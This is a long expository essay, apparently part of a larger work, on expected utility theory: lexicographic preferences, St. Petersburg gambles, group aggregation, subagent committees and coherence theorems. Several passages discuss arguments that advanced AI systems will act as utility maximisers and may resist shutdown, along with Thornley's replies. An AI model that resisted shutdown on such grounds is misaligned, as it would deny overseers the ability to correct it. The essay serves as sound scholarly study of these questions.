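Other results also describe the tie-breaking. According to the LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory*, Melvin Hausner developed a theory without continuity in 1952. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the utilities more directly. Each prospect gets a list of expected utilities, and the agent compares two prospects by the first entry where their lists differ, as in dictionary order. In a triangle the list needs at most two entries, because the first picks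 out a line and the second picks out a point on it.

### Having a chance

Without continuity, the exact wording of the independence axiom becomes important. Suppose someone cares only about having *some* chance of becoming world heavyweight boxing champion. They score a prospect 1 if it includes any chance of this and 0 otherwise, so they value a one-in-a-billion chance as much as certain victory.

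The score of a mixture is the maximum of the scores of its parts. So if X is at least as good as Y, mixing both with Z in the same proportion leaves the first mixture at least as good as the second. This satisfies a weak form of independence. But if Z includes a chance of the title, both mixtures score 1, so a strict preference for X over Y turns into a tie. This violates Fallenstein's version of independence, which requires strict preferences to stay strict. Given the other axioms, including continuity, the weak form implies the strong one, which is why textbooks can use either.

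Her theorem would fail with only the weak form. In the triangle, the would-be champion scores points 0 on the side where it has no chance of the title and 1 everywhere else. Every point on that side is right next to points that score 1, so no prospect is *much* better than any other. This agent isn't indifferent between all prospects, but no utility function that gives outcomes different values describes even its strongest preferences. It also has no direction in any useful sense, because once it has any chance of the title, it does nothing to increase that chance.

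### Can the lesser goal be ignored?

Fallenstein argues that an agent with an absolute priority might as well forget its lesser goals. Her first reason is that those goals matter only when two prospects tie exactly on the priority, which should be rare. Two prospects tie only if they lie on the same line in the triangle, or on the same plane if there are four outcomes. An ideal reasoner's probabilities take account of every hypothesis it can compute, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if any two of its finitely many plans tied.

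But all the lifeboats would tie if the genie were certain that the choice between them couldn't affect the chance of torture. Her argument depends on the genie never being certain of this, which is plausible for an ideal reasoner but not for people. As she points out, we treat heads and tails as exactly equally likely because working out which side of the coin is heavier isn't worth the trouble.

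Her second reason covers such cases. Even if an agent's rough estimates tie, the true expected utilities may not be equal. A better calculation might reveal a difference in the chance of torture, and by the agent's own standards even a tiny difference matters more than any number of lives. So the agent should keep calculating instead of turning to the lesser goal.

This works only while the agent has time to calculate. *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of someone bidding in the last seconds of two online auctions for socks, who cares about the colour of the socks but cares absolutely more about immortality. If they can't work out in time which socks would give them the better chance of immortality, choosing the colour they like isn't irrational, because as far as they can tell it doesn't reduce that chance. The genie could face a deadline too, so the human has a reason to include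 the lesser goal in the genie's formula. Without it, the genie might arbitrarily pick the slow rescue over the fast one.

Before the deadline, though, Fallenstein's second argument implies that the genie should keep refining its estimate of the chance of infinite torture while the ship sinks, as long as this might help at all. It would stop early only if delay seemed likely to increase that chance. So dropping continuity "makes no practical difference" only in the sense that the genie behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser that doesn't care about the people on the ship. Fallenstein draws much the same conclusion. She doubts that people would keep such preferences after thinking them through, although she doesn't consider them incoherent.

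### A game with no best plan

Fallenstein's results assume finitely many outcomes and available actions. A commenter on her post described a game that breaks both assumptions. You bet $1 that a die will show anything but a 1. If you win, your money doubles, and you must either bet all of it again or leave for good.

Each further bet multiplies your expected winnings by 5/6 × 2 = 5/3, so it always seems worth betting once more. But if you keep betting, you will eventually roll a 1 and lose everything. The commenter concluded that maximising expected utility can leave you with the least actual utility.

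Qiaochu Yuan replied that you should compare complete plans at the start. If you value every dollar equally, the plan to stop after n wins is worth (5/3)ⁿ dollars. Stopping after ten wins is worth about $165, although you have only a 16 per cent chance of winning all ten. The plan never to stop is worth nothing, so an expected utility maximiser wouldn't choose it. But there is no best plan, because whatever number of wins you plan to stop after, stopping one win later is better.

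Another commenter pointed out that most people value extra dollars less as they get richer. A player who starts with $1 million, and whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, should stop after 25 wins, with about $34 million in winnings. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so the problem returns if the prizes grow fast enough for each win to double the player's *utility*. Prizes can't keep doubling utility if it has an upper bound. If losing everything is worth 0 and nothing can be worth more than 1, the player should stop once their winnings are worth more than 5/6, because no prize could then justify another roll.

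### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

In the dice game, stopping after a fixed number of wins has only two possible results. A single prospect can also have infinitely many possible outcomes, and the VNM theorem doesn't cover such prospects. The LessWrong post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* proposes the name "extended VNM hypothesis" for the claim that a rational agent maximises expected utility for these prospects too.

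The standard example is the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and you get $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe a woman called Lin who values every dollar equally. If the game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing without a head, it would be worth n dollars to her:

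½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n

The full game is better than every shortened one, so she values a ticket above any finite sum, even though the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum.

Lin owns a ticket, and a stranger across town offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket for a separate series of tosses. The ride costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

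Predicting this doesn't protect her if the stranger instead comes to her and first reveals what *her* ticket has won. She knows she would then pay $100 to swap it for the stranger's, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have met the stranger and kept her ticket for free.

Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to a violation of what they call Countable Independence. Suppose we divide two prospects into matching parts with the same probabilities, possibly infinitely many. Under this principle, if every part of the first prospect is at least as good as the matching part of the second, and at least one is better, then the first prospect is better. With finitely many parts, this is equivalent to ordinary independence.

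Lin can't satisfy the infinite version. Her ticket is a mixture of $2, $4, $8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also a mixture of copies of itself with those same probabilities. Since she prefers the ticket to each prize, Countable Independence would require her to prefer the ticket to itself.

Anyone whose utilities have no upper limit faces the same contradiction, because we can replace the dollar prizes with outcomes whose utilities grow just as fast. A mirror-image gamble rules out utilities with no lower limit. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) credits earlier authors with showing that, given continuity, Countable Independence holds exactly when bounded utilities represent the agent's preferences.

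He then works out what happens without continuity. One goal can still outrank another absolutely, so the genie that puts avoiding torture first is allowed. But the utilities for each goal must be bounded, and the goals can't keep getting more important forever. Someone can put today's happiness absolutely above tomorrow's, tomorrow's above the next day's, and so on forever. But they can't reverse the order, because then every day would matter infinitely more than the one before, and a gamble over all the days would be better than any of its outcomes.

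Fallenstein would find it hard to accept independence but reject Countable Independence, the infinite version, because her reasoning about the bet with Omega seems to hold even if Omega could have left for any of infinitely many places. Someone who accepts resolute choice can resist both versions. Lin could decide at home to swap tickets whatever she learns, and she would then lose nothing. Russell and Isaacs dismiss this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide her in only one very special decision. But Fallenstein's genie only ever makes one decision, so it can't lose the way Lin does. The case for Countable Independence therefore has to rest on the reasoning about Omega.

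Bounded utilities have strange consequences of their own. A coastguard officer with bounded utilities can count one point for each of the 100 people on a ship, but he can't keep adding a point per person indefinitely. Suppose he values saving n people at n/(n + 1,000). Saving a million people is then worth about 0.999, and no outcome is worth more than 1. So if he could save a million people for certain, he would refuse any gamble with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of saving nobody, even if it would otherwise save everyone who will ever live.

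Russell and Isaacs are troubled by such cases and not sure what to think of them. In one example, Methuselah says he would give up a certain $1 for any chance, however small, of living longer, if the number of extra years were large enough. This seems reasonable, but if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar to him, his utilities must be unbounded. He would then give up any finite lifespan for a St. Petersburg gamble, even though the gamble is certain to give him a finite lifespan too.

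Fallenstein avoids the problem by assuming finitely many outcomes, since any finite list of utilities has a highest and a lowest. She argues that people and the AIs they build will probably be finite even if physics allows infinite computation, but concedes that a finite AI might build an infinite successor.

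## Can a group have a consistent direction?

Wei Dai raised this question under Fallenstein's post. Fallenstein holds that an agent with a consistent direction ranks two options the same way whatever else is available. Wei Dai pointed out that the standard methods for making joint decisions don't meet this condition. Does a group then have no direction? And if a person is a collection of parts with different values, does a person have none either?

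### Sharing a lifeboat

One of these methods is the Nash bargaining solution. The group works out how much every member would gain from each option, compared with what that member would get if the group failed to agree. It then chooses the option with the highest product of gains.

Suppose two coastguard stations share a lifeboat, and each station's officer cares only about how many people survive on his own coast. Plan A saves six people in the north and three in the south. Plan B saves four on each coast. If the officers can't agree, the boat stays in harbour and nobody survives. They score each plan by multiplying the number of survivors on the two coasts, so they choose plan A, which scores 6 × 3 = 18, over plan B, which scores 4 × 4 = 16.

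Now a fisherman offers to save two people in the south if the officers fail to agree. The southern officer then has less to gain from a deal, so plan A scores 6 × 1 = 6 and plan B scores 4 × 2 = 8. The offer makes the officers switch to plan B, even though the fisherman stays at home under both plans.

If the fallback never changes, Nash's method ranks all the options by a single formula. But the formula multiplies the members' expected gains, so it can violate independence, as Garrabrant's rule does for the parent with one car.

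### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what a group's direction must look like if it has one. He assumed that every member satisfies the VNM axioms, that the group does too, and that the group respects unanimity. In one version, this last condition means that if every member considers X at least as good as Y, so does the group. Then, apart from an arbitrary constant, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with no negative weights:

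u(group) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The triangle of prospects shows why. Suppose two officers must plan the rescue of the 100 people on the sinking ship together, and each holds one of the two views that the new coastguard officer couldn't decide between. On the scale from 0 to 1, the northern officer values saving 60 at 0.7 and the southern officer values it at 0.2. If the group's arrow lay outside the angle between theirs, some move would go forward along both officers' arrows but not along the group's. For example, a group that valued saving 60 at 0.9 would prefer the cautious plan to a 0.8 chance of saving everyone, although both officers prefer the gamble. So the group must value saving 60 at somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7, and the weights determine where.

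*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) discusses three problems with these weights. First, a weight can be zero, so the group may ignore the southern officer. A stronger unanimity condition prevents this by requiring the group to side with any member who has a preference when nobody else objects.

The weights also may not be unique. If a third officer values saving 60 at 0.45, the group gets the same result by giving him all the weight as by giving him none and weighting the other two equally.

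The economist Amartya Sen raised a more serious objection, that nobody can set the weights without first choosing a scale for each member's utilities. With equal weights, the first two officers value saving 60 at 0.45. But the southern officer's utilities could equally well be multiplied by ten, to 10, 2 and 0. Equal weights then give totals of 11, 2.7 and 0, which puts saving 60 at about 0.25 on the original scale. Unanimity therefore leaves the group with a range of possible directions, and the members need some other way to choose one.

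### Dropping the assumption about the group

Harsanyi assumes that the group satisfies the axioms, which is part of what Wei Dai was asking about. Nisan, another LessWrong contributor, drops this assumption in *A fungibility theorem*, using a result that Stuart Armstrong described earlier.

The members choose a policy for everything they might face, and they can pick between policies at random. A policy is efficient if no other policy is better for one member and at least as good for all the others. Nisan concludes that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with no negative weights.

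With two members, we can draw each policy as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities. Picking between two policies at random gives every point on the straight line between them, depending on the odds, so the region of available points is convex. An efficient policy lies on the region's upper right edge. We can draw a straight line through its point with no available points beyond the line, and the line's slope gives the weights.

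Wei Dai objected that a group might need different weights for different sets of options. Suppose the officers have ten days of lifeboat time to divide, and the boat saves one person a day on either coast. Nash's method gives each officer five days. This is consistent with equal weights, since every division saves ten people in total. If the boat could save two people a day in the north, Nash's method would still give each officer five days, because doubling one officer's gains doubles the product of their gains for every division. But with equal weights, the boat would now spend all ten days in the north, saving twenty people instead of fifteen. A weighted sum can give Nash's answer only if a southern life counts twice as much as a northern one.

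One reply in the discussion was that the officers should consider how likely each situation is and judge whole policies. Suppose the two situations are equally likely. If the officers wait to bargain until they know which one they are in, they save an average of 7.5 people in the north and 5 in the south. They could instead agree beforehand to keep the boat in the south for all ten days in the first situation and send it north for nine days in the second. They would then save an average of 9 people in the north and 5.5 in the south, which is better for both officers. This policy maximises a weighted sum in which a southern life counts twice in both situations.

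Wei Dai still doubted that efficiency was a reason to become an expected utility maximiser. The right weights depend on the probabilities the group starts with. If the members use Nash's method to find the weights, they have already made their decision, and an agent that maximises the weighted sum only repeats the calculation. In a note added to the post, Nisan accepted that it isn't clear whether a group should use its present or earlier beliefs.

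### Paperclips and staples

Fallenstein discussed a more extreme case with Wei Dai. One AI wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples. They agree that each has an even chance of getting control of the universe. If the paperclip AI gets control, there will be room for 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the staple AI gets control, there will be room for 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips.

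If the AI that gets control makes its own product, each AI expects ½ × 10¹⁰ of what it wants. If they instead agree that the AI in control will make whichever product the universe can hold more of, each expects ½ × 10²⁰, ten billion times as much.

But suppose the paperclip AI then learns that it has control. Under the agreement, it must make 10²⁰ staples and no paperclips. If the two bargained again, its fallback would be 10¹⁰ paperclips. This is also the most it could get, so the staple AI would have nothing to offer it. Nash's method therefore leads to staples if the AIs bargain before they know who has control, and to paperclips if they bargain afterwards.

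Armstrong had argued that this inconsistency shows Nash's method can't be correct. Fallenstein thought it was just another counterfactual mugging, because the number of paperclips in the world where the staple AI has control depends on what the paperclip AI would do if it had control instead. She would apply Nash's method once, using the probabilities at the start, and stick to the result, as an updateless agent does.

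But she wasn't sure that Nash's method was the right one. She suggested representing each member's bargaining power by a fixed weight and having the group maximise the weighted sum. In this case, the group makes whichever product there is more room for, unless one AI's product counts at least ten billion times as much as the other's. Finding out who has control doesn't change the weights, so the group keeps the same direction.

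If the weights changed depending on who was in control, the group would make paperclips under one ruler and staples under the other. It would then have only a rule that returns a direction, like the AIs whose goal mentioned "thisAgent". Fallenstein described fixed weights as an intuition, not a worked-out proposal, and she didn't explain how to set them.

### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

The two AIs agreed on how likely each was to get control. Suppose instead that each is 90 per cent sure it will get control, and that whichever does can make either one unit of its own product or two of its rival's. They consider a deal in which whoever gets control makes the other's product. With even odds, each would expect half a unit of its own product without the deal and one unit with it. But now each expects 0.9 units without the deal and only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 with it, so they unanimously refuse,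 even though they can't both be right about who will get control.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue that a group need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. They require the group to respect unanimity only in choices where the members' beliefs are identical. From this they derive that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

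Without such a restriction, a group usually can't maximise expected utility while respecting its members' unanimous preferences. Hild cites a 1995 theorem by the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin, which shows that if a group of two does both, its members must have either the same probabilities or essentially the same utilities.

Averaging probabilities can also make a group inconsistent over time, because the result depends on whether the group averages before or after updating on evidence. Suppose one officer gives a storm a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, so the group's average is 0.5. They then see a barometer reading that both consider four times as likely if a storm is coming. If the group updates its average, it arrives at 0.8. If each officer updates first, they arrive at about 0.94 and 0.5, which average 0.72. A group that plans to evacuate the harbour when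 the probability exceeds 0.75 would evacuate in the first case but not the second. Multiplying the officers' odds and taking the square root avoids this problem, since the group then arrives at 0.8 whether it combines the odds before or after updating.

### A committee in one head

Fallenstein was unwilling to treat a person as a group. She thought people were responsible for choosing a direction themselves instead of leaving it to a formula, just as they were for choosing trade-offs between outcomes. Wei Dai didn't see how responsibility was relevant. He was trying any promising way to find out what his preferences are, including thinking of himself as several bargaining parts.

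In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a committee ordering a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni, and either can veto a change. They will swap plain cheese for either topping, but they won't swap one topping for the other. The committee therefore has a gap in its preferences, and it keeps whichever topping it already has.

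Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. His main example is financial markets, because no trader has to accept a trade that makes them worse off. The trades the market as a whole will accept depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, so the market has no single utility function. He suspects human minds work similarly. His argument doesn't cover choices under uncertainty.

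A commenter pointed out that the gaps in the committee's preferences come mostly from the vetoes. Suppose the member who wants mushrooms can retaliate by removing the pepperoni from any pizza that has no mushrooms. The committee then moves from pepperoni to plain cheese, from cheese to mushrooms, and from mushrooms to both toppings, so it has a complete ranking. If instead whichever member gets their way always loses influence, the committee can go back and forth between pepperoni and mushrooms forever. The same two members can produce gaps, a complete ranking or a cycle, depending on how they make decisions. Wentworth agreed that a group's decision-making structure matters more than its individual members.

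### Contracts between the members

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about the vetoes. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue that the members of such a committee can do better by signing a contract that removes the gaps. They give themselves these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
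| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can be stuck with mushroom even when those two trades would have got them pepperoni.

Suppose that on ten of 30 evenings they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other twenty they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they never swap, so David gets 70 points in total and John gets 40. If both give up these vetoes, John's total rises to 70 but David's stays at 70, so David has no reason to sign.

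They can solve this by tossing a coin when they sign. John gives up his veto either way, and David gives up his only if the coin lands heads. On average, they still eat anchovy twenty times, but they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom ten times. David now expects 80 points and John 50. If the coin lands heads, the committee ranks every topping. If it lands tails, only the gap between anchovy and pepperoni remains, and a utility function can represent this by giving them the same value.

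The contract has demanding conditions. David and John must expect roughly the same offers, or there may be no odds that both would accept. Each must be able to bind himself, since David will want his veto back when they have anchovy and the next offer is pepperoni. They must also plan ahead when they sign but judge each later offer as if it were the last. Wentworth and Lorell admit this combination is odd, but think it makes sense if a designer, or evolution, sets the committee's preferences in advance. If the members look ahead while trading, they may want a mushroom pizza only because someone will swap it for sausage. The contract must then cover whole policies instead of single toppings.

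Thornley replied that the loss comes from vetoing offers one at a time, not from the gaps. He proposed that the committee reject any series of trades if another available series is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and choose freely among the rest. If David and John can see that trading for anchovy will let them trade for pepperoni, they make both trades without a contract. If they can't see this, they don't know they are missing pepperoni, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences.

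A designer who knows more than the committee might still want to fill its gaps. Thornley accepts this, but only if some series of offers are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent has a gap between A and B and chooses A with probability p. Half the time, choosing A means missing a better version of A, and the other half, choosing B means missing a better version of B. The agent makes the wrong choice with probability

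0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

so making it always choose A, or always choose B, doesn't help.

The two sides also have different kinds of agent in mind. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an agent with a gap between two options won't give up either one to get the other. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines a lack of preference as choosing between the options at random, partly because some choices have no obvious status quo to keep.

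A committee that follows Thornley's rule still has to settle on one plan. If it can choose between plans at random and rejects every inefficient one, then by Nisan's theorem its plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities, though their preferences don't determine the weights.

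## Can the conclusion be proved without assuming ordered preferences?

Nisan's theorem assumes only that a group never picks an inefficient policy, not that the group has preferences of its own. One might hope to derive a single agent's utility function in the same way, by assuming only that the agent avoids dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.

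Many people who write about AI safety have relied on theorems of this kind to argue that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems, which won't pursue such strategies, will behave like expected utility maximisers and may resist attempts to shut them down. Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports the claim about dominated strategies.

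In Schwarz's two-step argument, the VNM theorem gets only from the axioms to a utility function. The theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies, so money-pump arguments have to get from avoiding them to the axioms. Thornley traces the mistake of thinking otherwise to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claims to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. Omohundro overlooks completeness, so he treats the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity. For choices under uncertainty, he simplifies an argument by the economist Jerry Green. Green had assumed every VNM axiom except independence, and claimed to offer only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

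### Bets and beliefs

Savage's theorem, unlike the VNM theorem, doesn't take probabilities as given. If you would rather win a prize for drawing a red ball than the same prize for drawing a black one, Savage infers that you consider red more probable. He constructs your probabilities from many such comparisons. But his first axiom is that your preferences among actions are complete and transitive, so his theorem still assumes ordered preferences.

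Another of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, is related to independence. If two actions have the same result in some states, your preference between them must not depend on what that result is. Ellsberg's urn, in which one third of the balls are known to be red, challenges this principle. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two choices differ only if the ball is yellow, in which case both bets lose in the first choice and both win in the second.

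No probabilities fit both answers. The first requires P(red) > P(black), and the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which means P(black) > P(red).

Someone could give these answers by judging each bet by the mix of balls least favourable to it. Red then has a one-third chance of winning and black has none, while "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance and "red or yellow" has one third. Suppose this person holds two $100 bets on the same draw, one on black and one on "red or yellow". They would pay a dollar to swap the first for red, and another to swap the second for "black or yellow". Both the original pair and the new pair pay exactly $100 whatever colour is drawn, so they have lost $2. But this happens only if they judge each swap on its own. If they apply their rule to both bets together, they see that they are already guaranteed $100 and don't pay to swap.

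Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose the coastguard officer assigns a probability of 0.6 to a storm and 0.6 to no storm. He pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there is a storm and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if there isn't. He has spent $1.20 and will get back $1. As Thornley summarises the arguments, a bookmaker can guarantee that an agent loses money exactly when its degrees of belief break the laws of probability or it revises them by a non-Bayesian rule.

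These arguments involve dominated strategies, but they restrict only beliefs. Someone who uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² can have coherent probabilities, such as 0.6 for a storm and 0.4 for none. If she values every dollar equally, a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a storm is worth 36 cents to her on its own, and a ticket that pays a dollar if there isn't is worth 16 cents. While she holds both, she is certain of a dollar, and she won't sell the storm ticket for less than 84 cents. She would sell both for little more than 52 cents, and so lose money, only if she priced each ticket as if she didn't have the other.

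### Three boats

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closer to what the argument needs. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, gives a short version. It assumes a set of possible worlds, a utility function on outcomes, and an agent whose observations rule out some of the worlds. Every undominated strategy for responding to the observations is then one the agent could have reached by assigning probabilities to the worlds and updating them by Bayes' rule.

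Suppose the officer has to send out one of three boats before he knows what the weather will be. He values every life equally and hasn't assigned a probability to a storm.

| Boat | People saved in a storm | People saved in calm weather |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | 20 | 100 |
| Old | 35 | 75 |

Neither of the other boats beats the old one in both kinds of weather. But if he tosses a coin between them, he saves an average of 40 people in a storm and 80 in calm weather, so choosing the old boat is a dominated strategy. The old boat is also never the best choice, whatever the probability of a storm, because the large boat saves more people on average if that probability is above 0.375, and the fast boat does if it is below 0.625. Choosing the large boat isn't dominated, and it is the best choice if the probability of a storm is at least 0.5.

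The geometry is the same as in Nisan's theorem, except that the slope of the line now gives the odds of a storm instead of the members' weights. Abram Demski uses this connection in *Complete Class* (2018). He first gives a theorem that assumes the agent knows how probable each observation is in each state, and then one without that assumption, because he wants to argue for probability theory from scratch. He also derives a variant of Harsanyi's theorem by replacing states with people.

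The theorem gives the officer probabilities, but we had to give him utilities first. Thornley objects that this already assumes complete and transitive preferences. It also assumes that the officer averages utilities whenever he knows the odds. A colleague with the risk function p² would value the coin toss at 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 in a storm and 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 in calm weather. She would prefer the old boat in either case, so by her standards it isn't dominated. The theorem extends expected utility from known odds to unknown ones, so it doesn't apply to her, since she hasn't accepted expected utility for known odds.

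Even for people who have, the theorem covers only one set of options at a time. Someone who judges bets on Ellsberg's urn by the least favourable proportion of colours acts in each choice as if they had some probabilities, but not the same ones in every choice.

### Is this a dispute about a name?

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader complained that the same type of argument could be used to announce that there are no voting impossibility theorems. One would just attack the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, the best-known result about what voting methods can't do. Arbital defines coherence theorems broadly. Some show that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way to avoid a penalty. Others involve no penalty and only show that consistent beliefs or choices have a certain mathematical structure. Dutch books and the VNM theorem both qualify.

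Thornley rightly answered that the name doesn't matter, because the argument about AI still needs a theorem that nobody has produced. One could turn Gustafsson's money pumps into a theorem by adding decision-theoretic consequentialism and his other principles as premises, but anyone who already rejects those principles could reject the theorem for the same reason.

Yudkowsky's defenders instead point out that *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* never mentions the VNM theorem. They consider Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem more important, because these derive probabilities instead of assuming them. They take these results to show that an agent either acts like an expected utility maximiser or wastes resources such as money, which it wants or can exchange for something it wants. If an agent pays to get from X to Y, we can infer that it prefers Y, and if it could have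 got there for less in every possible world, it has wasted money.

This makes it harder to justify any behaviour by inventing a utility function for it, as long as the agent doesn't enjoy paying for its own sake. But it doesn't prove that preferences are complete, because the financial markets Wentworth described waste nothing in this sense and still have no single utility function.

Restricting what agents care about also stops them from explaining away apparently inconsistent choices. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes that every action has one certain result and that the agent values only the state of the world at a final time. Suppose a boat's pilot finishes in the northern harbour when he could have reached the southern one, and on another day, starting from elsewhere, he does the reverse. He can't strictly prefer either harbour, and since he values only where he ends up, the route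 can't explain his choices. But because nothing is uncertain in this setting, his choices don't reveal how he treats probabilities.

### Don't pick the wrong integer

Perhaps someone could still prove the missing theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states it as a conjecture about games with one player and an unlimited number of turns. A hidden state determines everything the player is unsure of, such as how the dice will land, and the player remembers everything he has seen and done. Some outcomes are better than others, but he needn't be able to compare all of them. According to the conjecture, any strategy is dominated unless it maximises expected utility for *some* probabilities and *some* utilities that respect the order of the outcomes. This conclusion is weaker than that of the complete class theorem, since we can choose the utilities after seeing the strategy.

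The post then gives a counterexample. The hidden state is an integer. The player can refuse to play, or he can pick an integer by pressing a button that many times. He loses if he picks the hidden integer and wins if he picks any other. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing.

Refusing isn't dominated, because any integer he picks might be the wrong one. But it doesn't maximise expected utility. Suppose he gets a cookie if he wins and dies if he loses, and he considers dying a million times as bad as the cookie is good. He should play if he can find an integer with a probability below 1 in 1,000,001. Any list of 1,000,002 integers must contain one, because otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1. However bad losing is, a long enough list contains an integer that is safe enough to pick.

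A reader thought this showed only that dominance is too weak a test, since a player who turns down every good bet because he might lose seems to be doing something wrong. The post's author accepted that the test might be too weak, but found it hard to state a stronger one, because we can't call a bet good without mentioning its odds, and the theorem was supposed to show that the player should think in terms of odds.

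The counterexample needs infinitely many integers. If there were only ten, and the player thought them equally likely, refusing would maximise his expected utility whenever losing was more than nine times as bad as winning was good. The post derives the conjecture from the complete class theorem for games in which only the first action matters. This derivation also requires some limit on the options, because a player could name any integer in a single turn. Fallenstein's genie has finitely many actions, so it would never face this game. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds when the number of turns is limited.

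### Choosing a successor

Another approach drops dominance and asks which agents would appoint successors that act as they do. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the chance to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it builds only successors that think similarly in that respect. An AI that wants only paperclips builds only successors that want the same. An agent that accepts any plan with a high enough expected utility would approve of a successor like itself, but it might also approve of a maximiser, because it expects a maximiser to do well enough.

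*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* turns this idea into a theorem. Its agents don't need to have preferences. Each agent faces a "scenario", an ordered list of prospects, one for each available action, and may choose among the actions at random. The set of outcomes is finite, and the theorem relies on two assumptions.

1. Consequentialism: the agent's choice, including any randomness in it, depends only on the list of prospects. Always taking the first action satisfies this, and so does taking the action whose expected value is closest to 12.
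2. Reflective stability: a retiring leader has to appoint a successor, who will face one of several scenarios. The leader knows how probable each scenario is, and the appointment doesn't affect this. If one of the candidates would produce the same prospect as the leader in every scenario, the leader must choose in a way that gives the same overall prospect as appointing that candidate.

According to the theorem, an agent that satisfies the first assumption also satisfies the second if and only if it maximises expected utility. Here, maximising expected utility includes following a rule for breaking ties.

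The proof is about the moves an agent rejects, where a rejected move is the change in probabilities from the prospect the agent chose to another it could have chosen. The first lemma is that if a stable agent rejects a move in one scenario, it never rejects a move in the opposite direction in another.

Anyone who makes Allais's popular choices does this. When they take the certain $1 million, they reject the move (0.10, −0.11, 0.01), where the numbers are the changes in the probabilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. When they take the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, they reject the reverse move, (−0.10, 0.11, −0.01).

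Suppose the director of a charity chooses like this and is about to retire. There are two candidates for her job. After the appointment, a fair coin will determine what her successor faces. In both versions of the story, heads brings the choice between the certain million and the gamble. In version A, tails brings the choice between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. In version B, tails brings an 11 per cent chance of $1 million whatever the successor does. The candidates would act as follows:

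| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, heads | Certain million | Certain million |
| Version A, tails | 10 per cent chance of $5 million | 11 per cent chance of $1 million |
| Version B, heads | Gamble | Certain million |
| Version B, tails | 11 per cent chance of $1 million | 11 per cent chance of $1 million |
| Overall prospect in either version | (0.05, 0.5, 0.45) | (0, 0.555, 0.445) |

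In version A the first candidate would do what the director would have done, and in version B the second would, so stability requires her to appoint the first candidate in A and the second in B. But the list of overall prospects is the same in both versions, so the first assumption requires her to make the same choice in both, which contradicts stability. The general proof builds the same pair of stories from any two opposite moves.

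So a stable agent never chooses at random between actions with different prospects, because it would then be rejecting opposite moves within a single scenario. The parent who tosses a coin to decide which child gets the car is therefore not stable. Suppose the younger child has a 50% chance of getting the car regardless, and otherwise the parent's deputy decides. To give the children equal chances overall, the parent should want a deputy who gives the car to the older child rather than one who tosses a coin as the parent would.

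### From rejected moves to a direction

The second lemma is that any weighted average of two rejected moves is also a rejected move. Suppose a biased coin determines which of the two scenarios the successor will face. One candidate would act as the leader would, and the other would make whichever move the leader rejects in that scenario. A stable leader appoints the first, and so rejects the average of the two moves, weighted by the coin's odds. By the first lemma, the two moves can't cancel out.

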